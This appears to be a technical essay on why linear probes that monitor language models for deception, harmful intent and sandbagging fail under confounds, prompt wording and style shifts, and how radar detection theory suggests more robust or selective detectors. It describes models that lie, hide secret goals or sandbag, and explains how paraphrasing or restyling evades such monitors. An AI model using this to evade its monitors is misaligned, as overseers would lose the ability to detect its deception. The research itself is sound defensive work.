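Apollo Research's summary of its own study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), lists some of the probe's errors. The probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception and, for no apparent reason, on one plainly honest response. It fired far less on unrelated chat, so Apollo Research suspects that it partly detects text about deception, whether or not the text is deceptive.

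The 1% figure therefore doesn't apply to honest text about deception. We can roughly estimate the difference for a dataset with the lowest value in both ranges, assuming Gaussian scores with equal spread. Deceptive responses would score 4.0 standard deviations above unrelated chat, but only 2.5 above honest responses in the same scenario. The honest responses would then score 1.5 above unrelated chat, and the threshold would flag about 20% of them.

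### Confounds in the template

A probe's builder estimates the signal s from the average difference between harmful and harmless texts. If the harmful examples also differ in topic, phrasing or length, the estimate is s + c, where c is the effect of those other differences. The fitted template is then Σ⁻¹(s + c), which also responds to harmless text that shares the harmful examples' topic, phrasing or length.

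Suppose harmful texts in the fitting data average 2 units higher along a direction for harmful intent and 3 units higher along a direction for alarming vocabulary, and the background is white with a variance of 1. The fitted template is then (2, 3). We can compare it with a template for intent alone, setting both thresholds for 1% false alarms on ordinary harmless text.

| | Fitted template (2, 3) | Intent alone (2, 0) |
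|---|---|---|
| AUROC on similar data | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| Harmless texts with alarming vocabulary flagged | 57% | 1% |
| Harmful texts with alarming vocabulary detected | 90% | 37% |
| Harmful texts with ordinary vocabulary detected | 11% | 37% |

Ordinary validation favours the fitted template because the held-out texts come from the same source as the training texts, and in that source alarming vocabulary is good evidence of harmful intent. The problem shows up only in texts with unusual combinations of features, such as alarming vocabulary and harmless intent.

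In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for malicious requests on harmless requests that resembled malicious ones. The probes were linear classifiers fitted to the last token's activation in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open models from 2024 and 2025. They were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious requests while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, they had it paraphrase these harmless requests to change the sentence pattern.

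The classifiers flagged the following shares of the harmless requests derived from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of malicious requests:

| Model | AdvBench, same pattern | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, same pattern | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

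Most of the false alarms disappeared when the pattern changed, although the requests were equally harmless before and after. Some may have come from odd text, since GPT-4o was told to pick replacements that sounded like the original words, and this can produce phrases such as "lauder clothes". But the classifiers also flagged 40–80% of the safe requests in XSTest, a set of natural questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

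The same classifiers missed harmful requests that lacked the familiar surface features, as in the two-number example. A classifier for Llama 3.1 70B, trained on one collection of malicious questions, detected only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues also showed that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached accuracies of 84–100% on the original datasets. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that words alone can separate the datasets but not that the probes rely on them. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the language models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so the models can recognise harm, but the probes failed to detect it from the activations they read.

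### Properties that coincide throughout the fitting data

A larger sample from the same source will contain more exceptions if a confound is only partly correlated with the target, but if the two coincide in every example, more data of the same kind can't show which one the probe detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the language model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. A probe reads the activation just before the answer.

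The argument has four steps:

1. On every ally trial, the true bit equals the answer that the game prescribes. Fitting a probe for the truth on ally trials therefore uses exactly the same labels as fitting one for the prescribed answer, and gives the same weights.
2. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. A score that ranks these trials correctly by one property ranks them in reverse by the other, so the probe's two AUROCs add up to exactly 1.
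3. Validation on held-out ally trials can't reveal which property the probe follows, because the two labels are equal there as well. The probe can be right every time in either case.
4. Adding rival trials with the true bit as their label makes the two properties disagree. A probe that follows the prescribed answer now makes errors during fitting, so fitting moves the weights towards the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it gave rivals a false answer on every trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, but a probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the truth, although a researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide it.

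The filter equation suggests when such a reversal happens. Let u be the change in the activation when the true bit changes from 0 to 1, and v the change when the answer does. On ally trials both changes occur together, so the fitted signal is u + v. On rival trials the answer goes the other way, and the signal that arrives is u − v. If the background is white and u and v are at right angles, the template u + v shifts the score in proportion to

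(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

The probe ranks rival trials correctly if the truth affects the activation more than the answer does, and in reverse if the answer has the larger effect. With lengths of 2 for u and 3 for v, its AUROC is 0.995 on ally trials and 0.16 on rival trials. If the probe is instead fitted to an equal mixture of the two kinds of trial, v is equally common at both values of the bit, so it drops out of the fitted signal and becomes part of the background. The template is then u, with an AUROC of 0.92 on both kinds of trial.

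Jayabahu's results are broadly consistent with this. In the models whose layers the paper plots, the ally-fitted probes that reversed at the end were still correct at earlier layers, where the network has presumably done less to prepare its answer. The ally-fitted probes did not reverse in two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that v reflects the answer the model is about to give rather than the one the game prescribes.

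The ambiguity also arises without reward training. Jayabahu also used 15 system prompts to instruct Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals. For one prompt, a probe fitted on that prompt and another fitted on a reference prompt both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had an AUROC of 0.986.

The mixed probes had about twice as many examples as the ally-fitted ones, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal numbers. The argument still shows that more ally trials alone could not have settled what the score meant. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may read a retained copy of it. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying.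 Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

Many lie detectors are fitted on data in which telling the truth coincides with following instructions or giving the likelier answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three open models. The models answered factual questions either as the normal assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes did well, but the system prompt alone was enough to predict which answers were false. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers in each pair after the same character prompt.

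They also built a test in which a true answer always breaks an instruction. For instance, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". Selected AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Data used to fit the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
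| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements in chats | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near zero in the last column means the probe nearly always gave a higher lie score to a correct answer in the wrong brackets than to a wrong answer in the correct brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and that one did poorly on most of the other tests.

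The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own linear probe. Its fitting data include questions that the model is instructed by the system prompt to answer wrongly, so the true answer differs from both the instructed answer and the likely one. The probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising because it was fitted on similar conflicts. The 0.976 is better evidence because the fitting data contained no such characters.

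### Wording in the prompt

Activations also reflect the earlier text, including any instruction to lie. A common way to build a deception probe is to give the model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to lie, then fit the probe to tell the two cases apart. Since the statements are identical, the fitted template captures only the effect of changing the instruction.

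Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 probes of this kind to Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The variance alone doesn't establish this, because a probe that detected the tone or wording of the instructions would depend on the prompts just as much. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 3 that counts against their reading. The models had often answered truthfully despite being told to lie, so 29–41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive. This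 made no difference to the AUROC, which means the probes were distinguishing between the prompts rather than between lies and truths.

Natarajan and colleagues describe false alarms that fit this explanation. Their baseline probe, which used the prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The model had instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving information out, and was answering a customer who asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. A probe fitted with prompts about overt lies correctly scored the answer as honest.

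On a set of such role-based questions, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.374, while the best probe for a particular type of deception reached 0.697. The researchers picked that probe after seeing the results, so 0.697 is somewhat optimistic. When they repeatedly split the datasets in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time.

We can measure a probe's reliance on wording by removing the wording. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) does this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out revealing tokens, such as those in system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The paper also tests probes on models trained to show a behaviour without describing it. The AUROC on these models was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

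These are missed detections, but the same reliance on wording also causes false alarms when the wording appears without the behaviour. For example, a harmful-intent probe could fire when a user quotes a threatening message and asks whether to call the police.

Some probes can still detect falsehoods that the text doesn't reveal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with different secret goals. Both denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe made from a small transformer separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was trained mainly on lies that the surrounding text exposes.

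### Changes in background style

A template that matches the target can still raise more false alarms when the harmless text changes. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, the spread of the matched filter's score rose from 0.6 to 1.28 when the numbers were no longer correlated. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate would then have a 14% rate, although the average harmless input is no closer to the target than before.

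Kumar tested how style affects probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on plainly written data. Kumar then presented the material in eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. When Kumar added four of the styles to the fitting data, the mean AUROCs for these two models on the other four styles were 0.979 and 0.983.

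A shift in the background can leave the AUROC unchanged. If pirate talk raised honest and deceptive scores equally, for example, the AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would flag many more honest responses. Kumar's AUROCs did fall, so the change in style must have done more than shift all scores equally. It either spread the scores out or turned the signal away from the template.

An input's length can matter as much as its style. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long, and they identify this as a main obstacle to using probes in practice.

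### Faults of the data or of linear templates

Kumar attributes the fragility to narrow training data rather than the form of the probe. Most of the evidence supports this. In the experiments by Kumar, Jayabahu, and von Klinski and colleagues, linear probes trained on better data succeeded where those trained on worse data had failed. Using more flexible classifiers with the original data did not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues replaced their linear classifier for Gemma 3 4B with a small neural network, it still flagged at least 70% of the harmless requests that kept a malicious pattern.

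Hollinsworth and colleagues took the idea much further with FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 varied transcripts. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the dataset includes both "yes" and "no" replies after honest answers and after deceptive ones, so neither the reply nor the earlier answer alone predicts whether the reply is false. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length.

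They tested the resulting probes on agents that pursue a hidden task while working on an open one. Detection improved steadily as they used more of the dataset, and showed no sign of levelling off when they used all of it. On most of the larger models, their linear probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of more complex designs. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe reached 0.89, a small neural network reading the same token reached 0.94, and two designs that read many tokens reached 0.98. About half of the gap between 0.89 and 0.98 therefore comes from the probe being linear, and the rest from reading a single token.

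Better data can't supply a signal that the activations don't contain. In the example with harmful intent and alarming vocabulary, if the developer adds examples until the vocabulary is equally common in both classes, the template becomes (2, 0). The false alarms on alarming words disappear, but the AUROC falls from 0.995 to 0.92. If there were no intent signal either, the probe would do no better than chance. The sandbagging probe's AUROC of 0.51 on models that never describe the behaviour looks like such a case, though a probe fitted on those models might find a signal that the original missed.

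A developer also has to know which properties to separate. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confounds. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so some other property must have skewed its scores.

A single template may not be enough if the target is several different things. On the ten deception datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used, the best single probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.797 when they chose the best probe for each dataset. Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because the largest principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. But this result doesn't count against linear probes, because the probes that did well with five or more components still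 computed one weighted sum, and so used one template. The failure of probes to transfer between types of deception is better evidence for needing several templates.

A linear probe adds up evidence, so a large amount of one component can make up for the absence of another. A detector that measured the angle to the template would penalise an incomplete match. Better training data can remove a component that doesn't belong in the template, but it can't make a weighted sum require all the components that do.

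### Checks for confounds

The most direct check is to test the probe on texts with only the target property or only the suspected confound, and compare the results with those for texts that have both or neither. The false-alarm rate should be about the same on harmless texts with the confound as on those without it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses this design for probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

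If a probe fails this check, fitting both a linear probe and a more flexible one on all four groups can help locate the fault. If the linear probe succeeds on new examples, better data are enough. If only the flexible probe succeeds, the linear template is at fault. If both fail, the activations at that layer and token may not contain the target.

Researchers can also look for confounds without new texts. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* starts from the difference of means between texts with and without a behaviour. It then removes the direction in which activations vary most within each class, recomputes the difference, and measures the cosine between this whitened direction and the original one. A low cosine suggests that something other than the behaviour dominates the original direction. For refusals, the cosine was at least 0.92 in Llama 3, 0.54 in Gemma 2 and 0.12 in Mistral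 7B.

The next step is to erase each direction from the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. In Gemma 2, erasing the plain direction raised the refusal rate, which should have fallen, by 3 percentage points, while erasing the whitened one lowered it by 17. The method treats the plain direction as reliable if the cosine is at least 0.80, a threshold chosen from the same experiments.

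Matched-filter theory shows that this comparison can mislead in both directions. The example with two correlated numbers contains no confound, but the cosine is only 0.71 because the background is correlated. In the example with alarming vocabulary, the background is white, so any whitening that treats all directions equally leaves the template unchanged. The cosine is therefore 1, even though the probe flags 57% of harmless texts that contain alarming words. A low cosine is a reason to investigate, but a high one doesn't rule out a confound.

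Erasing a direction tests whether the model uses it, but a detector can be good even if the model doesn't use its direction. Jayabahu's mixed probe identified the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Other methods try to identify the confound itself. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses 50 examples that lack the concept to fit a second probe to features that accompany the concept but aren't part of it. If this probe and the original point in similar directions, the original probably relies on those features too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* breaks the activations into principal components and uses a language model to judge which ones seem to represent deception in general, based on the texts that activate each one most and least. A probe restricted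 to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible selection on reports of insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to represent surface features of its training data.

Researchers comparing prompts or versions of a model need to know whether the activations or the probe changed. When Jayabahu scored 14 system prompts with a new probe fitted for each, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one fixed probe, it ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent difference between the prompts came from refitting the probe.

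## Filters that reject partial matches and filters built for the worst case

A linear probe measures only how far an activation extends along one direction, so a large enough activation can reach the threshold even if almost all of it points elsewhere. Radar engineers have the same problem with strong echoes from directions where the antenna isn't pointed, and they have developed detectors that also check how much of the input doesn't match the template. They have also studied the opposite problem, in which the template is slightly wrong and a strict detector would reject real targets.

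### Weak targets and strong partial matches

Suppose the background is white with variance 1 and the template has length 1. One input has length 4 and points exactly along the template. Another has length 40 and a cosine of 0.1 with the template, so it is about 84° away. Both score 4, or 16 when squared, so no threshold on the score can separate them. A threshold on the squared cosine would separate them, because it is 1 for the first input and 0.01 for the second.

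If the best possible SNR for a signal is d and its mismatch angle with the template is θ, the signal moves the matched filter's score by d cos θ standard deviations and leaves a part of size d sin θ outside the template. For the longer input, these two parts are 4 and 39.8. The matched filter discards the second part, although it is strong evidence that the input is not the target.

Whether a detector should reject such an input depends on what caused the mismatch. *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* lists errors in the antenna array and manoeuvring targets as causes for which an operator still wants a detection. The operator doesn't want one when the cause is jamming that enters from the side. Engineers call a detector robust if it tolerates mismatch and selective if it does not. Coluccia, Fascista and Ricci (2019) write in *CFAR Feature Plane* that a radar needs some robustness while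 searching for targets and selectivity when locating one.

### Detectors that measure the rest of the input

The standard radar detectors estimate the background covariance from K samples that contain no target. Write Σ̂ for this estimate. Two numbers then summarise an input x:

E = xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x

A = (sᵀΣ̂⁻¹x)² / (sᵀΣ̂⁻¹s)

E is the squared length of the whitened input, and A is the part of E that lies along the whitened template. Radar detectors use the squared score because the phase of the echo is usually unknown. Coluccia and colleagues show that a large family of detectors depends on the input only through A and E, and that its members differ in how they weigh A against E.

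The adaptive matched filter, which two groups derived independently in the early 1990s, uses A alone. It is the ordinary matched filter with an estimated covariance, scaled so that its false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the true covariance.

Kelly's older test, from 1986, uses A/(K + E). Kelly compared the probability of all the data, including the K background samples, with and without a target, and in each case chose the values of the unknown quantities that made the data most probable. The input therefore counts as further evidence about the background. If much of it lies off the template, the background may be noisier than estimated from the samples, and the match is less convincing. With many samples, one more makes little difference, so Kelly's test approaches the adaptive matched filter.

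The adaptive coherence estimator uses A/E, the squared cosine of the angle between the input and the template after whitening. Kraut and Scharf (1999), in *The CFAR Adaptive Subspace Detector is a Scale-Invariant GLRT*, derived it by Kelly's method, but let the noise in the input be stronger or weaker than the noise in the samples by an unknown factor. Multiplying the input by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged.

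*An adaptive array detector with mismatched signal rejection* (Kalson, 1992) adds a parameter ε to Kelly's test to make its selectivity adjustable. The modified test is A/(K + εE), which is the adaptive matched filter when ε is 0 and Kelly's test when ε is 1.

With 32 background samples and an estimated covariance that happens to be exactly right, the two inputs above have these scores:

| Detector | Score | Exact match, length 4 | Partial match, length 40 |
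|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive matched filter | A | 16 | 16 |
| Kalson's detector, ε = 0.5 | A/(K + εE) | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Kelly's test | A/(K + E) | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Coherence estimator | A/E | 1 | 0.01 |

Each detector has its own scale and threshold, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

### Giving partial matches another explanation

These tests compare two hypotheses, a target plus noise and noise alone. A strong signal from the wrong direction fits neither, but it may fit the first slightly better because part of it lies along the template. Pulsone and Rader (2001), in *Adaptive beamformer orthogonal rejection test*, presented a detector that deals with this by adding a fictitious signal to the "no target" hypothesis. This signal has unknown strength and lies at right angles to the template, so that a mismatched input fits the "no target" hypothesis better.

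The effect is easiest to see when the background is known. The part of the input off the template has squared length E − A. If there is a target, noise has to account for this part. If there is none, the fictitious signal accounts for it, and noise has to account for A instead. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore

A − (E − A) = 2A − E

This is 16 for the exact match and 16 − 1,584 = −1,568 for the partial match. An empty input has a value of 0, so it looks much more like a target than the partial match does.

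With an estimated covariance, the score becomes (K + A)/(2K + E). A later version defines orthogonality after whitening and uses the score K(K + E)/(K + E − A)². For large K, both scores rank inputs in nearly the same order as 2A − E.

*Multichannel signal detection in interference and noise when signal mismatch happens* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the exponent 2 in the later version with an adjustable parameter κ. Its detector also removes known interference first. Without that step, setting κ = 0 gives a detector that measures only the total energy E and doesn't use the template, κ = 1 is equivalent to Kelly's test, and κ = 2 gives the version above. Larger values make the detector even more selective.

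### What selectivity costs

A selective detector also rejects true targets that differ from the template. In 16 dimensions with known white noise, a detector that uses the cosine needs a threshold of 0.56, or an angle of 56°, for a false-alarm rate of 1%. As a target at 60° from the template becomes stronger, its cosine settles at 0.5, so the detector misses it however strong it is. The plain filter detects it easily, since a target of length 40 at this angle still scores 20. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the cosine threshold rises to 0.78, and the detector rejects any strong target more than about 38° from the template.

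Most detectors that reject partial matches also miss more exact matches. Coluccia and colleagues simulated radar signals in 16 dimensions with 32 background samples and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The coherence estimator and both fictitious-signal tests detected fewer exact matches than Kelly's test at the same signal strength. The energy detector, which ignores the template, needed targets about 5 decibels stronger, or 1.8 times the amplitude.

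One of their own detectors avoided this loss. It computes how much more likely the pair A and E would be with a matching target of one preset strength than with no target. With the strength set to 10 decibels, it detected as many exact matches as Kelly's test and rejected mismatched signals about as strongly as the best selective detectors. With the strength set to 20 decibels, it behaved almost exactly like the robust adaptive matched filter. So a detector can be selective without missing more exact matches, at least in Gaussian noise.

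Robustness can come with little loss of performance in these conditions too. *Design of robust radar detectors through random perturbation of the target signature* (Coluccia, Ricci and Besson, 2019) adds a random component of unknown strength to the "target" hypothesis. If the target matches the template, the estimated strength of this component is usually zero and the detector reduces to Kelly's test. If it doesn't match, the extra component can absorb the difference. In the paper's simulations, the detectors performed almost as well as Kelly's test on exact matches and found more targets than it did at a squared cosine of 0.46, or a mismatch angle of 47°.

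No detector can be both robust and selective towards the same mismatched input. A radar can instead use a robust detector to find candidates and a selective one to check them. *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* describes many such pairs, including the adaptive matched filter followed by the coherence estimator. An input has to pass both thresholds, so the pair rejects weak inputs that happen to have a high cosine as well as strong ones that match poorly.

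### Designing for the worst template error

An engineer can also plan for mismatch when choosing the weights, and keep a plain linear score. Suppose the true signal is s + δ, where the error δ is unknown but no longer than r. The worst error points directly against the weights and lowers the score by r‖w‖₂. A robust matched filter therefore maximises the SNR that remains:

worst SNR = (w·s − r‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw)

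Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation in which s equals a multiple of Σw plus a multiple of w. Solving it for w gives

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹s

up to a positive factor, where I is the identity matrix. The filter is the matched filter for a background with an extra variance of λ in every direction. The two constants are related by r = λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹s‖₂, so a larger possible error requires a larger λ.

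Kassam and Poor reviewed this kind of worst-case design for signal processing in 1985. Engineers use the same idea in antenna arrays to protect against pointing and calibration errors. They call it diagonal loading because it adds λ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Statisticians know the formula from ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. For two equally common classes, ridge regression gives weights in exactly the direction this formula gives.

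In the earlier two-number example, with s = (1, 0.1) and background variances of 1 and 0.0001, an extra variance of λ = 0.01 protects against a template error of about 0.1.

| | Copy of the signal | Robust filter, λ = 0.01 | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0.1) | (1, 10) | (1, 1000) |
| SNR if the template is right | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Worst SNR if it is off by 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
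| Distance from the average target to the boundary | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The robust filter's guarantee is the best, but only slightly better than that of a copy of the signal, and its SNR is only a fifth of the matched filter's. The shift in the second number is the best evidence, but an error of 0.1 could cancel all of it, so it is no longer reliable.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed error. If the template can be off by only 0.05, the second number still shifts by at least half its usual amount. The best λ is then 0.0001, a hundredth as large, and the ordinary SNR stays at 10.0. Protecting against small errors barely reduces the detector's performance here, but protecting against slightly larger ones removes most of it. Choosing λ therefore requires a realistic estimate of how wrong the template could be.

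Diagonal loading is also used to cope with too few background samples, like the shrunken covariance in Lee and colleagues' probes. *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* includes it among the methods for this problem. *Optimal Design of the Adaptive Normalized Matched Filter Detector* (2015) combines a similarly regularised covariance with a cosine-type score and derives a way to choose the amount of regularisation from the data. A value of λ that works well on new data from the same source may be correcting errors in the covariance, and may still be too small to cover errors in the template.

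### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

For a linear detector, adversarial training leads to almost the same calculation. Suppose an attacker may change any input by a length of at most ε. The attacker can move a target towards the threshold by ε‖w‖₂ in score, and a non-target the same distance the other way. Together, these changes shrink the gap between the two average scores by 2ε‖w‖₂. With Gaussian classes of equal covariance and a threshold halfway between them, accuracy under attack is

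Φ( (w·s − 2ε‖w‖₂) / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

where Φ is the same Gaussian function as in the formula for AUROC. The weights that maximise this are those of the robust matched filter with r = 2ε.

For a linear detector, it makes no difference that a template error is the same for every input while an attacker can choose a new change each time, because the worst direction is always along the detector's weights. Adversarial training usually minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, which can change λ but not the form of the solution. That form agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that adversarial training blends the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix.

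In the example, the filter with λ = 0.01 is close to the best possible for ε = 0.05:

| | Copy of the signal | Robust filter, λ = 0.01 | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets missed without an attack | 31% | 16% | 1 in 4 million |
| Targets missed after the worst change of length 0.05 | 32% | 31% | 48% |

The improvement under attack is modest. A larger λ can't restore the evidence the attacker can remove, and a change of length 0.1 would make the robust filter miss half the targets as well.

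The correspondence depends on measuring changes by their Euclidean length. If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, the penalty is 2ε‖w‖₁, which tends to set small weights to exactly zero and doesn't have the form of diagonal loading. In a deep network, adversarial training also changes the layers that compute the features. A probe's λ protects it only against small movements of the activation, and a user who rewords a request may move the activation much further.

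### Cosine scores for activations

Nobody appears to have tried Kelly's test, the coherence estimator or the fictitious-signal detectors on a language model's activations, but their theory gives some idea of what to expect.

A cosine score has the clear advantage of ignoring an activation's overall strength. *Comparison of Hand-held WEMI Target Detection Algorithms* (2019), which compares detectors for electromagnetic sensors, gives this as the main difference from the ordinary matched filter. Kraut, Scharf and McWhorter (2001), in *Adaptive Subspace Detectors*, explain that a cosine threshold has the same false-alarm rate for all backgrounds centred on zero whose contours of equal probability are ellipsoids of the same shape, whether or not they are Gaussian. If a new writing style doubled the spread of harmless activations in every direction, a plain probe's false-alarm rate would rise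 from 1% to 12%, while the cosine's would stay at 1%. The cosine would offer no such protection if the style shifted the average activation or increased the spread mainly along the template.

Rejecting partial matches gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. In the example above, the exact match had a cosine of 1 because the calculation left out the noise. Whitened noise in N dimensions has a typical length of √N, which is 4 in 16 dimensions but 64 in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise makes up most of the length of both inputs, so their cosines hardly differ, at about 0.062 and 0.053. The table assumes white noise and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

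| Dimensions | Cosine threshold | Exact matches flagged | Partial matches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.56 | 90% | almost none |
| 100 | 0.23 | 95% | almost none |
| 4,096 | 0.036 | 95% | 90% |

The plain filter would flag 95% of both kinds of input in every row, so dividing by the length of a full activation helps very little here. A stronger partial match would be flagged even more often, because its cosine would rise towards 0.1, well above the threshold of 0.036.

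The fictitious-signal test fails because, in 4,096 dimensions, noise makes E − A vary with a standard deviation of about 90, so a target that adds 16 to A is too small to distinguish from the noise. If a developer had 100,000 background samples, Kelly's test would hardly be selective, because K + E would be only about 1.5% larger for the partial match than for the exact one.

Reducing the activations to about 100 dimensions before computing the cosine would solve this problem in the example, but this works only if the retained dimensions include the content that distinguishes a partial match from a target. Without that content, the two inputs become identical.

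Even in a suitable space, a cosine score could miss harm that is mixed with other content. Suppose the harmful part of a request contributes 4 along the template, and a long, innocent programming task contributes 10 in other directions. In 16 dimensions, the task and the noise together lower the cosine to about 0.35, well below the threshold of 0.56, while the plain probe still scores 4. Radar engineers can often assume that an echo comes from a single object, but a message can easily contain both an ordinary task and a harmful one. A cosine is therefore more suitable as a second check on inputs that a plain probe has flagged than as a replacement for the probe, and the check would need a loose threshold.

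A developer who tried this would need to change the radar formula in two ways. The probe should keep the sign of the cosine, because squaring it gives the same score to activations that point directly toward the template and directly away from it. The developer should also subtract the average harmless activation before measuring the angle, since the angle depends on where the origin is. The background estimate matters as much here as it does for the matched filter; *Comparison of Hand-held WEMI Target Detection Algorithms* calls it paramount for both methods.

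### Probes restricted to a subspace

In radar, a "subspace" detector replaces the single template with several directions and measures the energy of the input in all of them together. Kraut and colleagues describe subspace versions of all the main detectors. A subspace detector can find a target anywhere in the subspace, but it also picks up noise from every direction in it. For a target of length 4 in white noise, going from one direction to ten lowers the detection rate from 92% to 58% at a 1% false alarm rate.

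The closest experiment with probes, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, still uses a single template for each probe. It removes most directions from the activations, keeping some chosen from the 100 largest principal components, and then fits an ordinary linear probe to what remains. The researchers used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They fitted the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception.

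| How the probe's inputs were chosen | AUROC, reports of insider trading | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13 or 14 components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The third row comes from a greedy search that repeatedly added whichever component most improved the result on the new data. The weights still came only from the role-playing scenarios. The search needs labels that a developer would not have, so it shows what is possible but is not a practical method. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, so there was little to gain.

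Simple rules did not find the right components. Choosing those with the largest variance fell far short of the greedy search on both datasets in the table, as did choosing those that the original probe weighted most. Choosing the components that a probe fitted on the new data weighted most worked well for insider trading but did worse than chance for sandbagging. Even if a component separates the new classes well, a probe trained on the old data can give it a weight of the wrong sign or size.

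In robust filtering, removing a component is equivalent to adding infinite variance to it, while keeping it adds none. Diagonal loading adds the same variance to every component, which is the right choice when the template error could point in any direction. Errors caused by confounds are probably more specific, because they lie along the particular features that accompanied deception in the fitting data. All the probes in this experiment, including the ordinary one, already had a penalty on large weights, so the ordinary probe's poor results suggest that such a penalty does not correct this kind of error by itself.

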